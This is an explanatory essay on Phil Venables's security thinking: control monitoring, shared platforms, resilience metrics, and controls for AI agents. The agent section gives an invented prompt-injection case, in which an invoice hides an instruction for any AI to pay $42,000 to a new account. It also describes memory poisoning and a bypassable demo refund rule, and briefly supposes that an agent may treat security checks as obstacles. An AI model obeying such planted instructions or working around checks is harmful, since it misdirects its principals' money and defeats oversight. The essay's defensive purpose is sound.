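# Phil Venables on security engineering, controls and AI

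## Security controls as products to be measured and improved, 2019 to 2024

Phil Venables is a computer security executive who began as a software engineer. He ran information security at Deutsche Bank before joining Goldman Sachs in 2000, according to the Center for Internet Security's profile *Phil Venables*. He spent 17 years as Goldman's first chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data, and then became its chief operational risk officer. He later became the first CISO of Google Cloud. Ballistic Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that backs only cybersecurity companies, announced in April of that year that he had joined, and he is now a partner there.

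Since 2019 Venables has described security as engineering, first in Twitter threads and then on his blog. The view has roots in his early career. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026 he recalled that in the 1990s security staff had to build or wire together most of what they used, so "pretty much the whole security team was essentially an engineering team". Regulation pushed many teams towards compliance work in the 2000s, and leaders later came in from the security services and law enforcement in response to state-backed attackers. Venables thinks the best teams have now returned to engineering. They build protection into the platforms their colleagues already use and try to make the secure way of doing a job the easy way.

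These teams build controls, which are technical or organisational measures that lower the likelihood or harm of an unwanted event. Examples include a second login step, a rule that two people must approve a large payment, and a tested backup. A control is different from a tool, since a company can own a vulnerability scanner and still lack the control "we scan every server each week" because the scanner reaches only half the servers. Control effectiveness is how well a control does what it is meant to do, everywhere it is meant to do it. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. The attack surface is all the places where an attacker could try to get in, such as open network services, user accounts and suppliers' connections.

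### Six forces behind most security problems

In *The 6 Fundamental Forces of Information Security Risk*, Venables traces most security problems to a short list of causes. He first posted the list as a Twitter thread in 2019 and does not claim that it is original.

1. "Information wants to be Free": data leaks unless someone manages it, and access to it degrades without rules.
2. "Code wants to be Wrong": people make mistakes in requirements, design and programming, and attackers can exploit some of them.
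3. "Services want to be On": the attack surface grows unless someone holds it down, and nobody checks a service that nobody knows about.
4. "Entropy is King": controls fail over time if nobody checks them, and so does the ability to recover from a failure if nobody tests it.
5. "Complex Systems break in Unpredictable Ways": simple systems that each work can still fail once engineers join them together.
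6. "People, Organizations and AI Respond to Incentives": security depends on what rewards people, firms and machines, and on biases that may not look rational.

The list is meant to direct effort towards causes. For example, many companies try to prevent data leaks with software that checks outgoing traffic for sensitive files. In his post *Force 1*, Venables counts this as treating a symptom, because the software inspects only part of the traffic and can't read anything properly encrypted. Treating the cause means attaching labels to the data itself and having every system that handles the data enforce each label's rules. He admits that this is hard and that the line between symptom and cause can be subtle.

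Venables's later argument depends mostly on the fourth force. It implies that a control can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, so an approval at launch is little evidence that the control still works a year later. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 50 controls and each has a 1% chance of silently lapsing in any month. If nobody checks them, about six will be off by the end of the year. If someone checks and repairs all 50 every month, the expected number off at any moment never exceeds 0.5. Venables calls the discipline of keeping the interval between checks short "control reliability engineering", by analogy with the teams that keep large websites running.

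The sixth force is the only one that mentions AI, and the post gives no example of an AI system responding to an incentive. "Incentive" here most naturally means whatever objective the developers trained the system to meet. On that reading, the point matters most for agents, AI systems that pursue tasks by taking actions through software tools, because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat a security check as an obstacle. Venables is more explicit about people and organisations. He wants security teams to reduce risks in order of priority while counting the opportunity cost and lost productivity, which makes the burden a control imposes a security concern in itself.

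### When deciding costs more than doing

The textbook rule is to spend no more on a control than the expected loss it would prevent. A 5% yearly chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $50,000 a year, so a control that halves that chance is worth at most $25,000 a year.

Venables argued in 2019 that this rule fails for cheap controls because it treats the assessment as free. Somebody has to estimate the chance of the loss, its size and the effect of the control, usually by interviewing the people who run the system and debating their answers. When that work costs more than deploying the control, it makes sense to deploy it and skip the assessment. Security teams should therefore work on making controls cheaper, because a control that is cheap enough no longer needs an assessment. One way to do this is to follow his later advice to "shift down", which means building controls into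 shared platforms so that everything running on them inherits the controls. He had been thinking about security in economic terms for some time. Gary McGraw, the host of the *Silver Bullet* podcast, recalled that the two of them wrote in 2008 about using an internal market to manage the hidden costs of maintaining software.

In a worked example with invented figures, a company is considering a second login step for each of its 400 internal applications. Assessing an application costs $3,000, and assessors would recommend the step for 30% of the applications, or 120. Each application has 30 users whose time costs $50 an hour, and the step takes each user an hour a year, so the friction costs $1,500 per application. The table compares the first-year cost of assessing all 400 and protecting those 120 with the cost of protecting all 400 without assessing them.

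| How the company supplies the control | Engineering per application | Friction per application | Assess first, protect 120 | Protect all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each team builds its own | $10,000 | $1,500 | $2.58 million | $4.60 million |
| Shared login platform | $500 | $1,500 | $1.44 million | $0.80 million |
| Shared platform, clumsy login (four hours per user) | $500 | $6,000 | $1.98 million | $2.60 million |

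The textbook rule works well in the first row. In the second, it costs the company $640,000 and leaves 280 applications with less protection. A security team could easily miss the third row, because the engineering is as cheap as before and only the users' lost time reverses the answer.

Let A be the cost of assessing one system, C the cost of deploying the control there, F the cost of the friction it causes, and q the share of systems that an assessment would find in need of it. Protecting everything is cheaper when C + F is less than A + q(C + F), which rearranges to C + F < A / (1 − q). With the figures above, the threshold is about $4,290 per application. Venables's own version, in which deployment costs less than assessment, is the case where q is zero. His condition is stricter than necessary, which helps his argument, because protecting everything can be cheaper even when that condition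 isn't met.

A control's friction recurs every year, while an assessment may last for several. Over five years, the shared platform in the second row costs $8,000 per application, mostly in users' time, and assessing first is again cheaper unless the company would have to repeat its assessments as the systems change. A control that was worth deploying everywhere at first can stop being worth it unless somebody keeps reducing the friction.

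### Improving a control after the risk is acceptable

Venables lists seven things still worth improving when a control already holds a risk at a level the organisation accepts: the customer's experience of the control, its cost, its efficiency, how easily staff can monitor it, how automated it is, its adjacent benefits, and its side effects. His posts on the six forces illustrate most of these well, though he wrote them to make other points.

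He writes in *Force 4* that in many organisations the real or perceived effect on customers is what limits security improvements. When another department redesigns how customers or employees use a system, he advises the security team to join in and strengthen logins, password resets and fraud detection at the same time. Cost falls when many systems share one implementation, as in the table. Efficiency is more about labour. An administrator who grants access file by file does far more work than one who grants it by job role, and the company may end up no safer.

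Venables wants engineers to write controls as code wherever they can and test them for correctness like any other program. He also wants them to mark any control that produces no usable data as due for improvement or replacement, even if it otherwise works. This rule is severe, and it has a drawback discussed below.

Adjacent benefits are those a control has for people who don't care about security. For example, a data label from *Force 1* that restricts who may read a record can also carry privacy rules. It can require systems to keep copies of the record in three separate regions, which the staff who keep services running will want anyway.

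Venables illustrates the side effects of controls with a story from an earlier job. His team regularly had to send a sensitive document to a financial regulator, and protected it with software that controlled who could read and print it. The regulator's staff wanted to share it more widely than the agreed policy allowed, and "asked" his team to turn the protection off. The control had worked perfectly, and Venables concluded that an effective control can expose the gap between the policy people say they want and the one they can tolerate. The episode also shows why a team might spend money making a control less annoying even when its protection is already good enough, because it may otherwise lose the control.

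Together, the seven improvements amount to managing a control as a product. It has an owner, users and running costs, it reports its own faults, and there is always a list of fixes for the next version. "Controls as products" is a summary of Venables's position, not a quotation. The closest he comes is the advice in *Force 4* to treat controls as "first class objects like other parts of a system's function". His book *Scaling Security*, due in February 2027, appears to go further, since the publisher lists "running security like a business" among its seven pillars. The comparison is weakest on feedback. A product manager can watch sales, but an absence of incidents can mean either that a control is working or that it has failed and no attacker has noticed yet.

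### Controls that everyone thought were working

Venables's best-known claim concerns that last possibility. Panaseer's *Continuous Controls Monitoring 101* (2019), an article by a company that sells monitoring software, preserves part of the thread in which he made the claim that year. He wrote that the controls that would have stopped an attack often "were thought to be present and operational" but were not. *Force 4* repeats the sentence and strengthens the claim, applying it to the vast majority of the attacks he knows about. He makes exceptions for attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws or manipulate an application's logic.

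The causes he lists are mundane: an upgrade undoes a setting, a supplier's patch reverses an earlier fix, or a team rushes a launch and skips the review. When someone investigating the incident asks, "But didn't we have a process to stop that?", it turns out that the process had worked until recently. He has seen the same problem outside security, in runaway reboots, duplicated transactions and faulty algorithms, where the circuit-breaker that should have halted the damage failed because nobody had tested it often enough.

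Venables finds companies' existing ways of looking for such lapses too slow or too dependent on opinion. In a typical self-assessment, managers report once or twice a year on whether their controls work, and without measurements they answer from intuition. He reports that when some organisations gave the same managers objective data, they raised significantly more problems. Audits and penetration tests (attempts by hired specialists to break in) find real faults, but only while they are under way.

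His answer is continuous control monitoring, meaning automatic, repeated checks that controls are present and working. The process he describes starts with a catalogue of the most important controls. Engineers then test for each control when they build or change a system, so a release without it fails. Once the system is running, software collects data from the control or sends it a harmless fake event to see whether it reacts. If the control isn't working, the organisation declares a "control incident" and handles it like a security incident, with escalation and a review afterwards, even if no attacker exploited the failure. The aim is to shorten the time between a control's failure and its repair.

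The idea of using fake events came partly from an incident in which one of Venables's teams noticed that its network intrusion sensors had reported nothing for several days. Sensors of that period produced constant false alarms, so the silence was suspicious, and the team found that a badly tested network change had cut them all off. The team then built and patented a system, known internally as "Phantom Recon", that fed artificial events into controls to prove that they were working. Venables credits part of the idea to radiation detectors in shielded rooms. Shielding blocks the natural background radiation, so a working detector and a broken one both read zero. Some makers therefore put a tiny radioactive source inside the detector so that a reading of zero always means a fault.

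This is a good argument for testing sensors, but it doesn't establish how many breaches begin with a failed control. Venables offers no count of incidents by cause, only cases from a long career, many of them presumably confidential. The available figures come from interested parties. Panaseer's *Why are security control failures one of the biggest challenges in cybersecurity?* cites the company's own survey, in which 82% of security leaders said that an event, incident or breach had surprised them by evading a control they thought was in place. One surprise in a career would be enough to answer yes, so the figure is weak evidence of the share of incidents that involve a failed control. Panaseer also cites the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, but an independent review of that attack criticised a "lack of cybersecurity controls", which is partly a different problem from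 installed controls that stop working.

Hindsight can also exaggerate the role of lapsed controls. A large bank has hundreds of controls, so after almost any breach an investigator can name one that should have stopped it. If controls lapse often at every firm, investigators will find lapses after most breaches, whether or not those lapses made the difference. Testing whether they did would require comparing how often the same controls lapsed at similar firms that were not breached. Venables's "vast majority" is therefore an expert's impression. It is plausible, and the remedy is probably worthwhile even if the true share is a good deal lower than he believes.

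### Coverage is easier to measure than risk

A sharper objection predates his thread. TaoSecurity's 2009 blog post *Control "Monitoring" is Not Threat Monitoring* criticized plans by the US standards agency NIST for "continuous monitoring" of government systems. It argued that checking more often whether systems comply with a list of controls still produces a compliance score. The post held that the numbers that matter are how many systems an adversary has taken over and how much data has been stolen, and that only a team that hunts for intruders can supply them. Panaseer's description of its own field seems to support the objection, because the monitoring it describes covers the security tools and leaves the search for breaches to others.

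Venables gives an example of this problem. Companies often insist on encrypting every disk. An auditor can verify this in an afternoon, and 100% coverage is achievable, so a dashboard would show the control working perfectly. But disk encryption mainly helps when someone steals the disk. Most intruders come in through compromised software or accounts, in which case the storage system will "merrily decrypt the data for the attacker". Venables says companies encrypt every disk anyway, partly because they expect to be publicly pilloried after a breach if they can't say the data was encrypted.

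His fake events are a partial answer. Sending a simulated attack through a sensor tests whether it detects anything, which is more useful than checking whether someone installed it. But the test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. Red teams, staff who act as real attackers, can find gaps between controls. Venables recognises this, though he classes their work as treating symptoms. In light of the 2009 objection, they seem to deserve a higher place, because they can show whether all the other checks measure the right things.

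Venables wrote a post on ten security metrics that he calls fundamental "but really hard". According to stdlib's summary, *10 Fundamental (but really hard) Security Metrics*, its premise is that security teams count what is easy instead of what matters. The alternatives include the share of a company's software that it can reproduce and the time it would need to restart the whole business from bare machines. These are leading indicators, which measure the conditions that produce good security. Companies usually look bad on them at first, which may be why few adopt them. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, similarly argues for measuring effectiveness instead of volume.

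The metrics post also covers a weakness in coverage figures. A claim such as "We protect 98% of our laptops" is only as accurate as the list of laptops, because an unprotected machine missing from the list lowers the true figure but not the reported one. Panaseer quotes Venables as saying that inventories are rarely accurate unless a process people rely on would fail without them. A list that the payroll or purchasing system depends on will stay more accurate than one the security team keeps for its own use.

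None of this shows how much control coverage reduces risk, and nobody else seems to have worked that out either. A University of Oxford study, *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls and the Real Value*, concluded that the value of complying with control standards can't be measured scientifically or verifiably. A company that follows Venables will know much more about whether its controls are running than about how much each one is worth. His rule about replacing controls that yield no data could make this imbalance worse. By the logic of his own sixth force, staff who lose controls they can't instrument will favour the ones they can, and so may overlook a control such as an experienced clerk who notices odd payments but produces no data.

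## Removing whole classes of risk and preparing to recover, 2024 to 2025

Monitoring shows which controls have lapsed, but it doesn't make a company's systems easier to change. By 2025 Venables was treating change as the harder problem. In tl;dr sec's *Google Cloud CISO*, an interview that year with the security researcher Clint Gibler, he said that enough experts can put one computer on the internet, have it do something useful and defend it "against all reasonable adversaries". The difficulty starts when a company has thousands of systems that depend on one another.

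Venables calls security that depends on experts' handiwork "artisanal" and wants companies to make it "industrial". SC Media's *Security must go industrial if it hopes to meet tomorrow's challenges*, an account of his October 2025 conference keynote, describes an artisanal programme as one that grows piece by piece as needs arise, which can work well while little changes. An industrial one relies on common tools, metrics and standards, and staff can replicate it quickly after a disaster. According to ISC2 (2025), the professional association that held the conference, his model is a semiconductor plant, not a 19th-century steel mill.

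### One switch, 18 months

Venables's favourite illustration comes from an earlier employer. His team wanted to move a directory server, which holds a company's user accounts, from an old encryption method called Triple DES to its successor, AES. The change was a single setting, but the team first had to upgrade the authentication systems that relied on the directory. That meant upgrading the network file software, which led to a database upgrade, which led to upgrades of many applications. The work took 18 months and touched every system in the company.

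He seems to have told the same story in the October keynote, with different details. According to SC Media, the company was replacing the server itself, had to test thousands of applications and needed three years. The events were more than a decade old by then, so neither duration is very reliable. In both versions, the staff knew from the start what to do and how to do it, and the dependencies caused the delay.

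Venables reads the Struts breaches the same way. Attackers exploited a series of flaws in Struts, a framework for building web applications, and critics blamed companies for not installing the fixes. Venables says some of those companies fully understood the danger, but the patched version changed how their application servers behaved, so they had to rework their own software before they could use it. This is a generous reading, and he named no company. A firm that had lost track of a server would look much the same from outside, and he told the keynote audience about one organisation that found 3,000 forgotten, unpatched servers.

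### Making a flaw hard to write

If every change is slow and expensive, it makes sense to choose changes that fix many things at once. A class of risk is a group of weaknesses with one cause, so a single design change can remove them all. One of Venables's examples is SQL injection. Many web applications build a database query by joining fixed text to whatever a user types into a form. If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by a database command where the program expects a name, the database may run the command, which can let the attacker read every customer's record.

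A company can search its code for such queries and repair them one at a time. Alternatively, its engineers can supply a framework that sends the query and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A strict framework also rejects any query text that a programmer didn't write in advance, which makes the flaw hard to introduce.

Suppose a company has 1,000 queries, 2% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch nine faults in ten. Two of the 20 faults remain. If developers write 500 more queries next year with the same error rate, they add ten faults and reviewers miss one, so the reviewing can never stop. With a strict framework, new faults can arise only where someone has bypassed it, and reviewers can give those few places their full attention. But somebody has to rewrite the old queries to use the framework, and their faults remain until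 that work is finished.

Google Cloud quotes Venables and his co-author Andy Wen recommending designs that "nullify classes of vulnerabilities and attack vectors". A framework can do this for SQL injection, but if a developer forgets to check permissions, the same framework will still run a well-formed query that shows one customer another's records.

For years the standard advice to developers was to "shift left", which means dealing with security earlier in a project. Gibler described how companies first scanned finished software, then had tools comment on proposed code changes, then had them warn programmers as they typed. Mistakes become easier to fix at each stage, but every programmer still has to read the warning and act on it. Venables thinks shifting left remains important. Shifting down leaves programmers with less to do, because a small team builds the control once, into the framework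 or cloud platform. The shared login platform in the earlier cost example made protection cheap in the same way. He would also put reliability features and the gradual release of changes into the platform, so that product teams can concentrate on what their software is for.

### Shipping with the safeties on

A platform's default settings are the simplest form of shifting down. Venables told SC Media that after some cloud breaches the provider blamed the customer for a bad configuration, but the customer "just ran with the default, and the default was wide open". When he joined Google, his team began reviewing every customer incident to see whether Google could have done more to help, and those reviews led to stricter defaults. He calls this attitude "shared fate", in contrast to the industry's usual "shared responsibility", which makes customers responsible for their own settings.

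In 2024 Google Cloud shipped more products with all of their security features turned on. Some of the changes broke things customers had already built, so the company introduced them in phases. Venables told Gibler that "something crazy, like 99.5%" of customers kept the controls on. He was recalling the number in conversation, and it measures acceptance of the controls, not whether those customers had fewer breaches. It also includes both customers who wanted the controls and customers who never checked the settings, though the controls protect both groups.

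The figure does address the fear that customers will revolt. Some of Venables's colleagues had the same fear when Google made a second login step compulsory for administrators, and he reports little pushback there either. Google could check whether the defaults prevent breaches by using its incident reviews to count how many cases began with an open default before and after the change, but Venables gave no such count.

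### What a factory measures

Counts of breaches and open vulnerabilities are lagging indicators, which measure outcomes. Venables wants companies to watch them but put most of their effort into leading indicators, which measure the conditions behind those outcomes. He compared security to manufacturing at a March 2024 panel held by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, and published in transcript as *Fortifying Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024). Factories check finished goods for defects, but most of what they measure is earlier in the process, such as the quality of the materials and the maintenance of the machines. If a factory gets all that right, he said, "you can't help but have the good outcomes".

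Venables often returns to one leading indicator, the share of a company's software that it can reliably build and deploy whenever it wants. When he calls a build "reproducible", he mainly means that the company can repeat the process automatically, though programmers sometimes reserve the term for a process that yields an identical file every time. According to stdlib's summary of his metrics post, a technology company might reach 80%, while most organisations are at 10% to 20%.

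The gap matters when, say, a flaw turns up in a component that 500 of a company's programs contain. Engineers would have to rebuild 100 of them by hand at 80% and 425 at 15%, and nobody may remember how to rebuild some of the 425. Venables told the ISC2 audience that a company in that position is "resistant to doing security change". A higher share also lets the company release products faster, which gives people outside the security team a reason to pay for raising it.

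He wants managers to read such scores without blame, since a team may score badly only because it took over a troublesome old system. This is sensible, because a team that expects punishment for a low score will avoid the systems that most need work.

"Can't help" is too strong, though. A company that can rebuild all its software in an hour can also spread a new flaw just as quickly, and it may still be slow to patch. Venables doesn't compare breach rates between companies that score well on these measures and those that score badly.

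### Restarting a company from nothing

Many companies test their backups by restoring a file. Cold start recovery is a much harder test, which means rebuilding every system the company has from blank machines and backups that an attacker couldn't alter. Venables says very few organisations know how long this would take them. He describes three ways the attempt goes wrong.

Some companies have saved their data but not the backup software, or not the catalogue that shows which backup holds what. Others discover that their login system can't start without DNS, the service that turns names into network addresses, and that DNS can't start without the login system. Nobody notices this circular dependency while both are running. Google's *Cyber-Physical Resilience and the Cloud* (2024), a paper from the office Venables then led, advises companies to map such dependencies in advance. It also recommends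 keeping the recovery instructions, and the tools staff use to talk to each other, somewhere that doesn't depend on the systems they are restoring.

The remaining problem is bandwidth. Venables has seen organisations with excellent backups take three weeks to recover because they couldn't copy the data back any faster. That is plausible, since copying two petabytes (1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits) over a 10 gigabit-per-second link takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, at full speed. At 70% of full speed, it takes more than 26 days. A link ten times faster would cut the 18.5 days to less than two. An organisation could also keep the slower link and restore the most important 5% of its data first, which would take about 22 hours.

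Measuring the restart time is useful partly because it requires an accurate inventory and working backups. According to Stdlib's summary, organisations that measure this time have cut it from weeks to days and then to hours, and can put a price on each improvement.

### The 2024 report to the president

Venables sees choosing which 5% to restore first as a large part of resilience. He developed the idea as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised the White House. He and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, led the working group behind PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024). The report covers physical systems that depend on computers, such as power grids and water plants. It defines resilience as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and accidents, and assumes some attacks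 will succeed.

The council's main proposal is that each sector set "minimum viable" objectives for the service it must deliver even in a crisis. Venables's example on the FDD panel was that no more than 50,000 people should lose clean drinking water for longer than five days. For banks, he would restore payments, payroll and credit cards quickly and let mortgages and mergers wait. The council also wants limits on how far any single failure can spread.

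Simple mathematics supports the emphasis on recovery. The share of time a system is available equals its average time between failures divided by the sum of that time and its average repair time. A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes ten hours to repair is available 99.0% of the time. Either doubling the time between failures or halving the repair time raises this to 99.5%. The council judged that faster repair is the better route in many complex systems.

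It proposed ten candidate leading indicators:

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Hard-restart recovery time | Time to rebuild a system from scratch |
| Modularity | Average impact of a single failure, including the failures it sets off |
| Internet denial | How well services run with no internet connection |
| Manual operation | How far staff can keep a service going by hand, and how often they practise |
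| Control pressure index | How much of a security goal rests on one control |
| Software reproducibility | How much software the organisation can rebuild and distribute repeatedly |
| Preventative maintenance | Share of operating costs that goes on upkeep |
| Inventory completeness | How much of the operation, including suppliers, is on a verified list |
| Stress testing | How many systems have faced an extreme simulated attack |
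| Common-mode failures | Which organisations would harm a whole sector if they failed |

The council set no required scores. It wanted companies to report voluntarily to the federal agency for their sector, and hoped that publicity would push the worst performers to improve. Its precedent was a 1986 programme that requires American factories to disclose their toxic emissions. Without such a requirement, companies with embarrassing numbers have little reason to report them. The council seems to have seen this problem, since it also suggested seeking a law to enforce disclosure.

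### When the platform fails

A platform that passes its protections to everything built on it also passes on its faults. Suppose 100 companies each run their own login system, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one company a year suffers a failure. If all 100 move to a shared platform with a 0.1% chance of failure, the expected loss falls tenfold, but a failure takes down all 100 together. The move may therefore conflict with the council's own objectives, which limit how many people can lose a service at once.

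PCAST's report describes a related problem. After an attack, people strengthen the part that failed, trust it more and make more things depend on it, which leaves the whole system more brittle. The report's example of excessive dependence is the US system that sends safety notices to pilots. Its failure in January 2023 delayed about 9,000 flights because pilots weren't allowed to take off without the notices. The council also argued that a patchwork of different systems can add resilience if people design and run it well. This is in tension with Venables's complaint, 20 months later, about "highly variable environments".

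His most direct answer came in May 2024, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *2024 Cybersecurity Symposium* (2024). He said that about 80% of the risk in society comes from about 20% of service providers. That concentration is dangerous, but he also called it a "massive opportunity", because improving those few providers helps everyone who relies on them. The ratio is a rule of thumb (he told Gibler that spotting 80/20 patterns is one of his favourite hobbies), but the argument is strong for a small water utility that could never afford its own security team. It explains how to make a shared platform fail less often, but not what the utility should do when the platform still fails.

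His other proposals have to cover that. Releasing changes in phases catches faults that show up quickly, but does little about a hidden flaw that every customer already has when an attacker finds it. Being able to operate in a degraded state helps whatever the cause. The council also suggested a wider range of suppliers, and Google's paper, which also promotes Google Cloud, recommends diverse designs to avoid "correlated failures". In October 2025 Venables leaned back towards uniformity, telling SC Media he wanted a network that would spread automatic fixes to thousands of systems once one of them detected a new attack. He said an attacker then "only gets to spend their attack once", but the network would spread a bad fix just as fast.

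Diversity is also expensive. A company with a second, different login system has to staff and test it, and loses some of the savings that justified sharing a platform. The expense is probably justified only for services within the minimum objective, so a bank might keep a separate way to make payments and accept that its mortgage service will stop.

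## Applying the same controls to AI models and agents, 2023 to 2026

Venables responded to AI by extending the controls companies already had. In June 2023 Google published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a guide for organisations that build or use AI models. Venables wrote the launch post with Royal Hansen, another Google security executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). He told Axios in *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023) that securing AI had turned out to be "quite resonant with how you think about managing data access".

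Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has six elements: extending existing protections to AI, watching AI systems for signs of attack, automating defences, applying consistent controls across platforms, continually testing and adjusting those controls, and judging each system's risks within the business process it serves. Google's launch post also lists dangers specific to AI: theft of a model, poisoning of its training data, extraction of confidential information from it, and prompt injection, which means slipping malicious instructions into text that the model will read.

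Google then took part of this work to an industry body. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced a forum founded by companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and housed at OASIS Open, a standards consortium. Venables later said on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that Google "handed that over", meaning SAIF, to an open foundation. *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (OASIS Open, 2025) describes a narrower transfer of SAIF data, including a map of AI risks, 14 months after the coalition's launch. Google still publishes its own list of controls, and *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Chuvakin, 2025) added technical guidance for its customers that December.

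### Five areas instead of thousands of attacks

By 2026 Venables thought that discussions of AI security focused too much on individual attack techniques. He said on Silver Bullet that poisoned models and malicious tools matter, but that the industry will face thousands of such techniques over the years. He would look for classes of control that stop many of them at once, including techniques nobody has invented yet. For example, if a company's customer-service agent can read orders but can't change bank details, an attacker can't get those details changed by tricking the agent, whatever technique they use.

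While still at Google, he described three areas of control in Computer Weekly's *Inside Google Cloud's secure AI framework*: software lifecycle, data governance and operational risk. By 2026 he had added two more, one for identity and access and one for testing and validation. Identity probably became a separate area because of the rise of agents, since permissions matter much more once a model can act.

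Software lifecycle risk comes first because a model is software. A company needs to know where the model came from, what it depends on and whether anyone has altered it. That includes tracking the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and "skills", the text files that tell an agent how to do a job. An attacker who edits a skills file can alter the agent's behaviour without changing any code.

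Data governance covers the data used to train, fine-tune and test a model. Someone has to record where the data came from and control who may change it, since poisoned data can produce a faulty model even if the code is correct. Venables says very few organisations have well-developed data governance. An agent's memory needs the same care as this data. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) describe in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* how an agent could summarise a malicious document, store the summary as a fact and let it influence later, unrelated tasks.

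Operational risk begins when the system goes into use. Guardrails, which are checks outside the model, block or limit what it may do, and filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. Identity and access controls determine which agents exist, which systems each can reach and what it may do there.

Testing practices need to change the most. Companies usually test ordinary software when they change it, but Venables says AI systems need constant testing because of drift, which is when a model's results get worse as conditions move away from those it was trained on. A supplier may also update the model, or the documents an agent consults may change, without anyone at the company changing the agent itself.

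A model can answer the same question differently each time, even if nothing has changed. If an agent mishandles one request in 200, a test of 100 requests has a 61% chance of finding no failures. Engineers would need to test about 600 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent would make about 50 mistakes. Venables says banks are better prepared because they already employ teams to validate their models. In other organizations, the job often falls to the CISO.

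### Checks outside the model

Testing can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but it can't guarantee that the next payment will be correct. Venables thinks business processes such as financial and health transactions need "absolute determinism", so that the same request always gets the same decision. His central design therefore puts fixed rules outside the model. The agent can propose any action, and ordinary software decides whether it goes ahead.

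In *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, an episode of the podcast Curiouser & Curiouser, he compared this to high-frequency trading, in which banks' algorithms place orders faster than people can follow. The banks run independent checks alongside the algorithms, including circuit breakers that detect when an algorithm is misbehaving and block it. A circuit breaker can be as simple as a rule that stops all orders once losses pass $1 million, whatever the trading strategy.

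The comparison with trading is weaker for office work. Trading produces numbers that quickly show when something is wrong, but an agent that drafts contracts may not, so someone has to decide what its circuit breaker should measure.

Writing the rule into the agent's instructions is not enough to enforce it. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, call such instructions "soft constraints" because prompt injection can bypass them and a model update can change how the agent follows them.

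### One payment from start to finish

An invented case shows how the layers work together. A manufacturer uses agents to pay its suppliers. An invoice for $4,200 arrives by email, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in it for any AI system to pay $42,000 into a new bank account.

Each agent needs an identity, and Venables describes three kinds. An agent with a delegated identity uses some of a person's permissions, which suits an assistant paying a bill for a clerk. An agent that regularly takes part in a business process can have its own identity and permissions. A temporary identity exists only for one subtask. At the manufacturer, a temporary agent reads the invoice, and a payment agent with its own identity submits the payment. The trick works on the temporary agent, which passes on the false amount and account number.

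The payment agent has permission to pay suppliers on an approved list, but not to add suppliers or change their bank details, so it cannot pay the new account. Díaz and colleagues would go further and fit the permissions to each task, so that the agent could pay only the supplier whose invoice it was handling.

An attacker with an accomplice at the real supplier would still have reason to request an overpayment to the usual account. The guardrail, which Díaz and colleagues call a policy engine, checks that request next. It intercepts an action and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to confirm it. In their example, the engine blocks purchases over $500 and asks for confirmation of those between $100 and $500. The manufacturer's guardrail compares each payment with the original purchase order, and blocks this one because the $42,000 payment doesn't match the $4,200 order.

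The payment system also has its own limits, such as a daily maximum for each supplier and a second approval for large sums. These catch requests that never passed through the guardrail, perhaps because an engineer forgot to connect it. Venables considers this layer very important. Companies train their staff but still build access controls, transaction rules and auditing into the systems staff use, and he wants the same for agents. The two layers need separate sources of information. If both rely on the same purchase order, an attacker who alters the order gets past both.

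Finally, the company keeps an audit record of the invoice, the agents involved, the proposed payment and the result of each check. In Saboo and Dong's example, an agent that issues refunds signs every database entry with a secret key, so a later scan can detect whether someone has changed a $149 refund to $10,000. The signature proves which agent made the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but an agent tricked into approving a $10,000 refund will sign that entry too.

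Their demonstration code also shows that a deterministic rule can be consistently wrong. To enforce the refund limit, the rule blocks a change to an order unless the command contains the text "149.00". A command that set the refund to $10,000 and mentioned 149.00 in a comment would pass. The code is only a demonstration, but it supports Venables's preference for limits in the payment system, which can compare the actual refund with the order.

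Such limits matter more for agents from outside suppliers, because a company can't count on those agents having the controls it would have built into its own. Controls shifted down into the systems where agents run also cover an agent that arrives unexpectedly inside a vendor's product. Venables says nobody has settled how the company should tell the vendor that it blocked such an agent. He also wants someone to investigate when an agent is repeatedly refused access, since the company may have given it the wrong permissions.

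He calls the shared layer that sets and enforces all this an "enterprise control plane". Much of it is still only planned. He says engineers invent new ways to connect agents almost every day, and he compares the present to the late 1990s, when companies had browsers, web servers and firewalls but no settled way to arrange them. As a partner at Ballistic, he has a financial interest in the subject.

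### When agents write and check the code

Limits in a payment system work only if the code that enforces them is correct, and AI may have written that code. Venables thinks AI-written code needs review but that there is far too much of it for existing review practices, and he admits these views conflict. His compromise, set out on Silver Bullet, is to keep human reviewers for the most critical code, such as the code that signs a bank's trillion-dollar payments or applies the master keys to its software. Agents could check much of the rest if they are sufficiently independent of the agents that wrote it.

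Venables doesn't say how much independence is enough, though the amount makes a large difference. Suppose an agent writes code with 1,000 faults and catches 90% of them, and a reviewing agent also has a 90% success rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, ten faults remain. If the reviewer can't detect half of the 100 faults that the first agent missed, and catches 90% of the others, 55 remain. Two copies of one model could easily have that much overlap in the faults they miss. A company could measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both agents miss, much as Venables's team once fed fake attacks to its sensors.

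He predicts that models will eventually write code with a lower density of vulnerabilities. But he also expects there to be 1,000 times as much software, so the density would have to fall a thousandfold to keep the total number of vulnerabilities the same.

### What the DORA survey measured

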